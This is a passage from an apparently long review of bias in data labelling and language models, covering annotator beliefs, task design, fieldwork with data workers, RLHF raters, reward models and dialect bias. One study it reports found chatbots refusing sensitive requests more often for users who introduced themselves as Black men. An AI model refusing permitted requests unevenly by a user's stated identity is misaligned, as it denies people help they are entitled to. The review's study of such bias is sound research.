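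The simplest explanation is that workers who saw only the text had pictured a different speaker, and revised their judgement when they learned more. Sap and colleagues also mention that workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white. The experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels with, such as ratings by AAE speakers, so it shows that the labels depended on the missing information but not which labels were right. That information was also a guess, since the researchers inferred each author's race from the words of the tweet.

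The classifiers in this study were small neural networks of a kind common in 2019, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to content moderation today. The experiment has dated less because it is about people.

### What annotators believe

A second project, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined which annotators find such posts offensive through two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five were merely vulgar. They then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post.

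In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that racist beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in ratings. More conservative annotators also tended to rate the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them.

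The effects were far weaker for posts in AAE. The correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and rating the posts as racist was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. The second study found somewhat clearer effects, with conservative annotators rating AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The paper's abstract describes "strong associations" between ratings and annotators' identities and beliefs, which is fair for the anti-Black posts but not for the AAE posts in the first study.

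To the researchers' surprise, Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Hiring more Black annotators is therefore unlikely to remove dialect bias by itself. The 2019 experiment suggests that telling annotators about the dialect might do more, although the two projects used different posts and questions.

In a pilot comparison, the researchers also examined Perspective, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other annotators (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The result is limited to the tool as it was then and to raters from one country in one political period.

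### How much an annotator's group explains

*Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes a study in which Republican voters rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic voters did, and the pattern reversed for statements by Democratic politicians. In another study it describes, American annotators who labelled videos of people washing their hands described videos from Africa more negatively than videos from Asia, and videos from richer households more positively than those from poorer ones.

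A difference between group averages may tell us little about individuals, so explaining an annotator's labels by her group can be an ecological fallacy. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that Black annotators rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than white annotators did, by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average.

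*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps predict a person's labels, using 111,780 labels that 5,002 people had given to online comments. The basic model learned to predict each person's labels from that person's earlier ones. A second version added a component for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third assigned people to groups at random.

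The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the accuracy score (out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. No difference in the study was statistically significant.

Group membership may still matter. The basic model already had about 17 of each person's labels on average, and these probably provided most of the information that age or gender could have added. A developer who knows nothing else about a new annotator might still learn something from her group. The study also left out race and politics, and politics was one of the better predictors in the work on anti-Black posts. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) partly explains why findings in this literature conflict. Some studies report that demographic information improves predictions, but they compare it with using the text alone, not with knowing which annotator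 is answering.

Studies also conflict for statistical reasons. Suppose ten men and ten women label 100 tweets each, and the women call 6 percentage points more of them offensive. An analyst who treats the 2,000 labels as independent gets a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap looks convincing. But some people call far more tweets offensive than others. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 7 points, because each group has only ten people. The gap could easily be due to which people took part.

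*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) shows that this choice matters in real labels. The researchers first fitted a simple model with annotators' demographic traits, then one that also allowed for differences between individual annotators and between tweets. The second model fitted the labels much better, and gender had no significant effect in it.

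*Who and What?* (May 2026) tested whether such effects hold up among new people by splitting the annotators of D3CODE, an international collection of offensiveness ratings, into two halves and analysing each separately. The only trait with an effect of its own in both halves was the weight people give to caring for others, which is a moral attitude, not a demographic category. About 40% of the effects that the analysis retained were combinations of a trait with particular kinds of words, and some of these, including one for Egyptian annotators and abusive words, appeared in only one half. A general statement such as "older annotators are stricter" will therefore often be wrong, even where age matters for certain posts.

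Labelling errors may depend more on the material than on who labels it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divided the variation in errors between documents, annotators and separate trials. The standard deviations were 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22, so documents accounted for 80% of the combined variance, annotators for 13% and trials for 7%. But these shares depend on how an error is defined. When the researchers used annotators' own judgments of whether their labels were correct, a basic version of the model attributed almost all the variation to the annotators.

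Demographics are thus a poor guide to how one person will label one item, but they can still matter for a whole dataset. If nearly all the annotators come from one group, even a small difference in average ratings between groups won't cancel out as the dataset grows.

### Instructions and missing options

The design of a labeling task can lead annotators to guess or keep them from guessing. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators had drawn boxes around people in OpenImages. A program first proposed labels for an image, and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes for the most specific confirmed labels. If both "person" and "woman" were confirmed, they drew boxes around women but had no instruction to draw them around anyone else. In one picture, where "woman" was confirmed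 but "man" was not, the men in suits have no boxes.

Schumann and colleagues had annotators relabel 100,000 of the images by drawing a box around every person and marking the person's apparent gender as mainly feminine, mainly masculine or unknown. The annotators chose "unknown" for 179,612 of 454,331 people, or 40%.

The original annotators had followed a different procedure for the validation and test images, drawing boxes for every confirmed label, including plain "person". Relabelling increased the number of people of unknown gender by only 4% in those images, from 39,019 to 40,751, but by 40% in the training images, from 99,248 to 138,861. The likely reason is that annotators of the training images, who could draw boxes only for men, women, boys and girls, had sometimes left out people they couldn't classify instead of guessing. In the training images, relabelling also added proportionally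 more feminine-looking people (22%) than masculine-looking ones (11%).

Annotators may not use an "unsure" option even when they have one. In the later labelling of COCO, workers could mark a person's gender as "unsure", and 29% of people ended up as neither men nor women, although the researchers had included only people who were large enough in the picture to judge. Garcia and colleagues offered the same option for a different set of photographs, with the background cropped out so that it couldn't influence the workers, and only about 1% of people ended up in neither category. Their photographs may have been clearer, or their workers may have been readier to guess.

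Caption projects often instruct workers to describe only what they can see, but *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) points out that workers can still project their view of the world onto the picture. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that the task itself encourages this, because workers look for something to add to a description of a dull picture when a client might reject one that is too general.

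Examples in the instructions may have a similar effect. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a review of research on annotators, Gautam and Srinath (2024) argue that instructions can prime people towards particular answers and that bias in AI systems often begins with those instructions, though they report no experiment of their own. When collecting the face descriptions, Gatt and colleagues gave volunteers few rules but showed them four faces, each with three sample descriptions written by people in a pilot study. If those samples contained guesses about character or nationality, the volunteers may have taken guessing to be part of the task. A project could test this by giving half its annotators samples with such guesses and the other half samples without them.

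The best direct evidence that instructions matter is still the 2019 experiment on tweets. The share of AAE tweets that workers called offensive to anyone fell by 9 percentage points when the instructions included a few extra words about dialect.

### Carelessness, disagreement and assumption

A wrong or disputed label can come from carelessness, from an honest difference of opinion or from an assumption about something the annotator couldn't see. The finished dataset doesn't show which of these produced it. Gautam and Srinath describe workers who enter arbitrary labels to earn money faster, but are more concerned about well-informed annotators who consistently disagree. Sometimes more than one answer is correct. For example, grammarians can analyse "social media" as an adjective with a noun or as two nouns.

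The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Paying more people to label each item reduces careless errors but not shared assumptions. If the developer keeps only the majority's answer, it also hides honest disagreement, so some researchers prefer methods that keep every label. The table shows the results one would expect from four kinds of test.

| Test | Carelessness | Honest disagreement | Assumption |
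|---|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the item again | The answer often changes | The answer usually stays the same | The answer usually stays the same |
| Many people label the item | Errors scatter | People divide along stable lines | People may agree and be wrong |
| The annotator learns the missing fact | Little change | Little change, if the dispute is about values | The answer changes |
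| The form offers "cannot tell" | Little change | Little change | Some people choose it |

Most published checks of label quality measure only whether annotators agree with each other, which can't expose an assumption they share. In Garcia and colleagues' data, all three workers agreed on a person's gender in 92.5% of cases, which could mean that the gender was obvious or that the workers relied on the same stereotype. Statistical models that separate people, items and repeated trials can distinguish carelessness from stable differences between annotators, but they can't detect a shared assumption either, because if everyone makes the same guess about a picture, there is no variation to model.

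Changing what annotators know is more informative than giving them a "cannot tell" option. The experiment on tweets gave annotators more information, and Garcia and colleagues gave them less by cropping pictures, although they didn't compare cropped with uncropped pictures. A "cannot tell" option is easier to use, but it catches only annotators who realise that they are guessing. An annotator who assumes that a woman with a baby is its mother may not notice the assumption.

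The image studies also lacked correct answers, because none of them compared annotators' labels with what the people in the pictures said about themselves. A researcher could photograph volunteers who had stated their gender, once with their faces visible and once in a helmet and goggles, against different backgrounds. Any increase in women labeled as men when their faces were covered would measure how much the annotators had assumed, and any further increase on a ski slope compared with a shop would measure how much of that came from the setting.

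## Interviews and fieldwork with data workers and dataset makers

Interviews and observation can show who decides on the annotation categories and what workers do with cases that don't fit. Schumann and colleagues had to infer from the number of boxes in OpenImages that annotators had probably skipped people whose gender they couldn't tell. A researcher observing the annotators could have seen whether they did, and asked them who had limited the categories to men, women, boys and girls.

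### Two annotation companies

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators US$1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The researchers watched projects under way in 2019 and held 24 interviews, some of them with managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that commissions labelled images.

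One project in Sofia was for a local computer vision company that wanted labelled faces for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The client emailed instructions telling annotators to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex (male or female), an age band and an "ethnicity" from a list of seven: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list mixes nationalities with much broader groups. It has no "cannot tell" option and no obvious place for people from the Middle East, such as the annotators.

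The researchers asked several times how anyone could assign these labels from a photograph. The question surprised Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, since everything he needed was in the email. When the interviewer doubted that she could tell whether a person was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the person's eyes. He also said that no annotator had asked him anything about this project, and took this to mean it was easy. The client required an answer for every face, so the annotators supplied one, and the finished labels would not show which answers were guesses.

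Workers who had doubts passed them upwards. In Buenos Aires, questions went from the annotator to a reviewer, then a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer there, was once certain of her interpretation, but when the client corrected it, she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Clients are entitled to consistent labels for their own products, but workers learn from such a correction what the client wants, which may differ from what the picture shows.

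The Buenos Aires team behaved similarly when it had no instructions. A large company was testing several annotation firms and asked each to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and sort them into categories of its own choosing. The team started with five types of vehicle and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they appeared. Its members worried about what the client expected, and the quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. They also saved time by having each annotator count only one type of vehicle, which left too few reviewers to check the counts.

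Miceli and colleagues conclude that research on biased labels has paid too much attention to annotators' personal views and too little to the people above them. The project on faces supports this only in part. The client's list of seven ethnicities made guessing necessary, because its email didn't explain how to distinguish a Japanese face from a Korean one. But the annotators had to rely on their own assumptions, so their beliefs could still affect the guesses.

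### Bias or power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that the word "bias" draws attention away from those who commission data. Their main example is Facebook's rule that people must use their real names. In 2015, Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its software failed to recognise their names. The software flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters.

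A developer might suspect that the training data had too few Indigenous names, and add more. The three researchers don't dispute this diagnosis, but they say it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the rule at all. More examples might have saved many of the accounts, but Facebook would still have judged everyone's name, including names unlike any in the new examples.

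They make a similar argument about annotators. They write that researchers trying to reduce annotator bias usually assume that each item has one true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that departing from it is harmful. To question the second assumption, they describe Melba, a retired Venezuelan who labels data to supplement a monthly pension worth about one US dollar. If a platform can ban her for ignoring instructions, she has good reason to follow them even when she disagrees.

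Other research in Venezuela and Argentina, based on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents, supports this. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, workers often found errors in their tasks. Many kept quiet because they feared losing the project or the job, and the software gave them no way to comment.

Miceli, Posada and Yang go too far when they write that data never represent an absolute truth and are therefore always biased. A phone can measure a driver's speed, and a laboratory test can show whether a patient has an infection. In such cases "bias" has a clear meaning, and researchers can estimate its size. Their argument is much more convincing for categories that exist only because someone defined them, such as "real name" or the seven ethnicities.

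The argument also depends on the kind of comparison it plays down, because people could see that the naming rule was unfair only by noticing whose accounts it closed. The rule is also a clear case of institutional bias, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. The three researchers add that a more accurate model can leave the rule in place.

### What workers add when instructions are silent

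Positionality is the way a person's background and place in society affect what she notices and how she interprets it. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, studied it by interviewing and observing freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images for computer vision. Some of the images needed labels for demographic categories or clothing.

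Clients often expected workers to be quick and objective, like a computer, but the researchers found that workers' perspectives influenced their decisions during both collection and labelling, and that social biases resulted when the client's instructions did not explicitly address that influence. In the Buenos Aires and Sofia fieldwork, by contrast, clients' views prevailed. Both findings can be true if workers follow instructions closely where there are any and otherwise use their own judgement, as the annotators in Sofia had to do with Japanese and Korean faces.

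Including collection in the study matters because a worker who chooses the pictures also influences who is in the dataset. Suppose a client asks for photographs of people in formal clothes without further details. One worker might send only pictures of suits and ties, while another includes saris. The first worker has labelled every picture correctly, yet women in saris are missing from her part of the dataset. An auditor who later found the gap would see an imbalance, although it began with an assumption about what "formal" means.

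More detailed instructions would not necessarily help, because clients' social positions shape their judgments too. The problem with the email in Sofia was the specific ethnic categories it used.

### The people who order and build datasets

*A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023) summarises a study by Wang, Shivani Kapania and Alex Taylor that surveyed 44 machine learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most respondents recognised that annotator diversity influences dataset quality, but few considered it when recruiting. They tended to choose annotators by language or location, and rarely by experience of the subject.

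The practitioners gave several reasons. Many hired through outside platforms and knew little about who did the work, and privacy law made it hard to ask. Deadlines were short and annotators were often in distant time zones, so practitioners resolved inconsistent labels on their own. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of people who commission data work, similarly reports naive or unchallenged ideas about who the workers are and what they can do.

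Practitioners also argued that some tasks have definite answers, so it doesn't matter who labels them. This is reasonable for drawing a box around a car. But Ali and his colleagues thought that a stranger's ethnicity was obvious, so the people doing a task may not be able to tell whether it has a definite answer. Recruiting by demographic group may still achieve less than its supporters hope, since group membership is often a weak predictor of how a particular person will label an item.

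Some dataset makers try much harder. For Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair described what had got in their way. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and took place between November 2023 and March 2024. Several of the obstacles came from institutions:

- **Inherited categories.** Medical datasets commonly record gender as male or female only. Curators who thought this inadequate still felt compelled to use it.
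- **Secretive vendors.** Companies that supply annotators may refuse to reveal who they are. One curator couldn't learn exactly what the workers earned, and another couldn't collect feedback from them because of how the vendor had designed its platform.
- **Pressure to show agreement.** Some curators wanted to keep annotators' disagreements on subjective questions. Reviewers at academic venues might still ask for a measure of agreement, and treat a low one as a sign of poor data.
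- **Quality filters.** One curator described filters that remove text in African American or Hispanic American vernacular because it isn't "perfect English".

The filters are a clear example of an institution's routine creating a dataset imbalance. After curators had collected the text, a quality rule removed more of it from some groups than from others. Collecting more text and applying the same filter would not correct the proportions.

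One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still had trouble finding any. Another, whose dataset covered Spanish and Arabic, left some decisions about the Spanish wording to the translators. Such wording choices can change what annotators think a label means, but they are easy to overlook because they come before any labelling.

### What small samples can support

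None of these researchers drew a random sample. The companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia had a social mission and were among those most open to visitors. In Sofia, the founder suggested whom to interview. Many of these people spoke limited English, and in two interviews another informant translated some or all of the answers. Workers interviewed under these conditions might well hesitate to criticise a client.

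Zhao and colleagues identify seven of their 30 curators as worried about fair treatment of data workers. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all curators with this worry would be wide, from about 10% to 42%. The interviews were also loosely structured, so a curator who didn't mention the subject may have had the same worry.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of researchers produced much of this work. Miceli and Yang wrote both papers on power, and Scheuerman worked on both the study of data workers and the study of curators.

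The email in Sofia proves that a client can prescribe a questionable set of racial categories and that annotators can apply it without questioning it. Even if such emails are rare, this one case is enough to rule out annotators' personal prejudices as the only human source of bias in labels.

Other claims are believable because people with different interests reported the same problem. Annotators said they seldom dealt with clients directly, and practitioners who commission labels said they could hardly reach the annotators. The two groups worked on different projects and had no shared reason to invent the problem.

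The researchers chose curators who had set out to make fair datasets, so the obstacles these curators faced show that good intentions are not enough. It is harder to say whether other developers face the same obstacles, because someone who never looks for annotators in a remote region won't discover how hard they are to find.

The fieldwork doesn't support the claim that clients' power affects labels more than annotators' beliefs do, because it measured neither effect. Interviews also can't show how much a model's outputs would change with different labels. To find out, a researcher could have similar groups of annotators label the same faces, some with the client's list and some with a list that includes "cannot tell", then train a model on each set of labels and compare the errors.

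### People who rate chatbot answers

Most of the workers in these studies labelled images. Chatbot developers also pay people to compare or rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here too, the developer decides who is qualified to judge and what question to ask them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how developers have made these decisions. In work published in 2022, Anthropic's researchers chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter raters by whether they agreed about which answers were helpful or harmful, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". DeepMind's researchers asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

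Raters have to make some assumptions under either approach. A rater who must pick the more helpful answer has to imagine who asked the question and why. A specific rule narrows the choice, but a rater may still have to decide whether "pay off your credit card first" counts as financial advice. Choosing raters for sophisticated conversation could also favour people with more education, though the comparison doesn't show that it did.

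Closer contact with the developer may help with such doubts. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared two groups of annotators who talked with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and who corrected its answers. The group in closer communication with the researchers produced better data. This fits the complaints in Latin America about silent interfaces, but the result concerns data quality in general, not fairness between groups of people. If the two annotator groups also differed in skill or experience, communication may explain only part of the difference in quality.

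Annotation work is also changing as models draft many labels and people check them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes this as a major shift. It reports that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. It also finds that workers with insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest opinion, because disagreement can cost them money. A count of papers can't show how many workers do this.

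A worker who checks a model's labels therefore has two reasons to approve a doubtful one. If a model has learned from earlier captions to label a snowboarder in a helmet and goggles as a man, the worker may see "man" already filled in and click to confirm it. The model's guess then enters the new dataset as a human-checked label.

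## Tests of language models and their training labels

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that on preferences. For many prompts, a person or another model picks the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

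Many reward models use a formula in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two answers say the same thing, one in standard English and one in African American English (AAE). If 60 of 100 raters pick the standard one, the answers' scores that best fit those choices differ by 0.41. More comparisons by similar raters would not shrink that difference, and tuning on the scores would push the language model towards standard English whenever two answers are otherwise equal.

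Institutional rules enter this process through the developer's rating guidelines, and raters fill in missing information when they apply them. Besides guessing who wrote a prompt and why, raters may judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject by how confident or thorough it looks. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that reward models rely on an answer's length and give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Raters who judged answers this way would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

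### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public test set in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with a rule-based program and checked whether the models still scored the preferred answer higher. Every model did worse on the translations. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but it scored an answer that gave the number higher in AAE.

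Some of RewardBench's labels are assumptions. For part of the collection, RewardBench pairs an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model and records the strong model's answer as preferred, though nobody compared the two.

The researchers also compared the scores that the reward models gave to the same text in each dialect, using the translated answers and 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. The table shows how many reward models had a statistically significant preference.

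| Texts | Standard English scored higher | AAE scored higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated by program | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The second row doesn't support reading the first as a uniform bias against AAE. AAE-speaking students had rated similar machine translations an average of 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores because the writing was awkward. The second row is also limited, because tweets without a prompt are unlike what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues think this explains part of the difference, and call for preference data written by AAE speakers.

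All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English when the prompt was in AAE. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. In a study the paper cites, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy is partly due to preference datasets containing very little AAE, which would be dataset imbalance. Raters who disliked the dialect could have caused the same result. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because nobody retrained a reward model with more AAE or with different raters.

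### Dialect prejudice in language models

The best-known test of the language models themselves is now mainly of historical interest, since the newest model it covered was GPT-4. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into standard English, asked 12 models what sort of person would say each one, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. Unrelated tweets in each dialect produced similar results. None of the prompts mentioned race.

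The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English (AAE) matched the 1933 answers most closely and included "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the same models' answers were much more favourable.

The models also associated AAE with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English. No court works this way, so the figures are weak evidence about real sentences, but they show that dialect alone changed the output. Tests with Appalachian English and with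 text containing errors suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Several 2026 studies have repeated parts of this work, mostly on models released in 2024 and 2025. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard English version better, though most differences were small or moderate. The differences usually grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) rose by 52%.

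Preference labeling also compares two answers side by side, so a developer who replaces human raters with a language model may be using it where its dialect bias is strongest. Kondapally and colleagues did not test this use directly, and they found smaller side-by-side effects in other versions of Llama.

Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the differences for two of the three models when they compared tweets side by side, but reduced them for two of the three when they rated tweets separately. In the 2019 experiment on offensive tweets, human annotators became more lenient when they learned the likely dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present their side-by-side result as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found that models gave favourable answers when race was explicit. The two findings can both be true, since Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally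 and colleagues named a way of writing.

The type of cue may also affect how a chatbot treats its own users. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open models on sensitive topics. Users who introduced themselves as Black men got more refusals. Requests phrased in AAE got almost none, and the answers were closer to the reference texts but also less sanitised. The researchers wrote the AAE request themselves, with some help from a language model. It opened with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" response, so the models may have reacted to its casual tone as much as to the dialect.

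### Models as annotators

Developers also use language models to label data, and dialect can directly affect those labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Google's Gemini to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE. Six open models labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. To separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, the researchers looked at posts where a model had given both AAE versions the same label. In 13% to 48% of these, depending on the model, the standard English version received a different label.

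The upper end of that range is misleading. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each model gave the two AAE versions the same label. The estimate is the share of all posts where the three labels matched, divided by the same share among posts whose two AAE labels agreed.

| Model | Same label for AAE and standard English | Same label for both AAE versions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
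| Gemma 3 | 85% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 80% | 92% |
| Phi-3 | 78% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 49% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 53% |

The last two models changed their labels almost as often when the dialect stayed the same as when it changed, so AAE explains little of their inconsistency. For the other four, dialect clearly mattered, with 13% to 21% of labels depending on it. The study didn't have human sentiment labels for both versions, so it can't show whether the models reproduced, reduced or exaggerated the differences that human labels would have shown.

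The same paper found that all six models gave higher probabilities to standard English than to AAE when continuing a passage in AAE. When the researchers asked the models to choose between two continuations, however, Gemma 3 picked AAE 63% of the time. A model used to edit or complete text could therefore remove a user's dialect when nobody asked for a correction.

Some researchers hope to recover the variety of human opinion by asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tried this with four small models and 13 American groups, defined by politics, sex, education, income or marital status. They used questions from Pew Research Center surveys and checked whether the model favoured the group's most common answer. The results below cover questions on which the groups' most common answers differed.

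| Method | Matches with the group's most common answer |
|---|---|
| No information about the group | 29.1% |
| One line in the prompt naming the group | 30.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers typical of the group | 37.7% |
| DPO on the group's preferred and rejected answers | 40.6% |

Naming the group made almost no difference to how well the models matched it. Training with DPO helped more, but unevenly. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and DPO roughly doubled that gap. Before training, they matched men slightly better than women. Afterward they matched women better, because the match improved about three times as much for women as for men.

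The training also removed differences of opinion within groups by design. If 55% of low-income respondents chose one answer and 45% another, every training pair marked the first as right for low-income people. The researchers do not claim to reproduce the spread of opinion inside a group. A developer who used such a model in place of 100 low-income annotators would get answers closer to one opinion repeated 100 times than to the group's range of views.

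GPT-4 showed a similar flattening when Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated an older medical experiment in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*. In the original study, 222 medical students and residents rated the pain of a Black and a White patient from 0 to 10. In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro each participant's age, sex and training year and asked the models to rate the pain as that person would. The middle half of the trainees' ratings ran from 6 to 9, while the middle half of GPT-4's ran only from 7 to 8.

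The main aim was to test for false beliefs about biological differences between races, which may lead doctors to undertreat Black patients' pain. The trainees and the models rated 15 statements, 11 of them false. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements as at least possibly true, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant. Neither the models nor the trainees gave significantly different pain ratings to Black and White patients overall.

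With all the raters combined, those who held more false beliefs were less likely to give a Black patient a high pain rating. Deb and Rodman report that this held for both models and people, but their data are too imprecise to show it. The confidence interval comparing the effect of false beliefs on GPT-4's ratings with their effect on the trainees' ratings runs from 0 to 1,313, where 1 means no difference. The design also can't show where a model's false beliefs came from. They may have been in its training text, or the model may have been imitating what a second-year student would say. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

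### What models fill in when a prompt leaves it out

Annotators who couldn't see a person's gender often wrote "man". Language models similarly add details whenever a prompt describes somebody incompletely, and those details vary with the subject.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to finish a very short story about a talking animal of unstated gender, such as a bear or a rabbit. They compared the resulting 23,800 stories with 1,327 that readers of an online magazine had written from nearly the same prompt.

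| How the story refers to the animal | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| "She" | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| "It", "they" or only the animal's name | 57.2% | 46.7% |

The models wrote "he" about as often as people did, but "she" only a sixth as often. The models also differed widely from each other, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about male animals in 65.2% of its stories. Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned models towards neutral wording, and that this has mostly displaced female characters. This explanation remains a guess, because they had no versions of the models from before tuning to compare.

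Image generators also tend to depict men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that prompts naming jobs without a strong gender stereotype produced men 68.3% of the time. The figure was 93.0% for jobs stereotyped as male and 22.5% for jobs stereotyped as female. For jobs where men are the majority, the generators produced a higher share of men than labour statistics report.

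Generated medical records show the same exaggeration. Hospitals and researchers want artificial patient records for teaching and for training other models, because real ones are private. For *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven open models, all now old, write 140,000 records of patients with 20 diseases, and compared them with real American patients. About 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women, but women made up 97.3% of the multiple sclerosis patients that one model invented. Another model made 95.7% of its patients with high blood pressure men, when the real share is 52%. On average, the models understated the share of Hispanic patients by 12 percentage points.

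Part of this could come from the way models generate text. Developers often use a setting that favours likely words over unlikely ones, and a strong version of it cubes the odds. A model that had learned the correct odds of a patient with multiple sclerosis being a woman, about 3.1 to 1, would then write 31 women for every man, or 97%, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found. For high blood pressure, however, cubing the odds would raise the share of men only from 52% to 56%. A model that makes 96% of these patients men must already have been strongly skewed towards men, whether by its training text or by tuning.

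Guesses in such records can cause dataset imbalance. A developer who trained a diagnostic model on those 1,000 patients with high blood pressure would have data on at most 43 women, although women are nearly half of real patients.

### Learned from text or added by tuning

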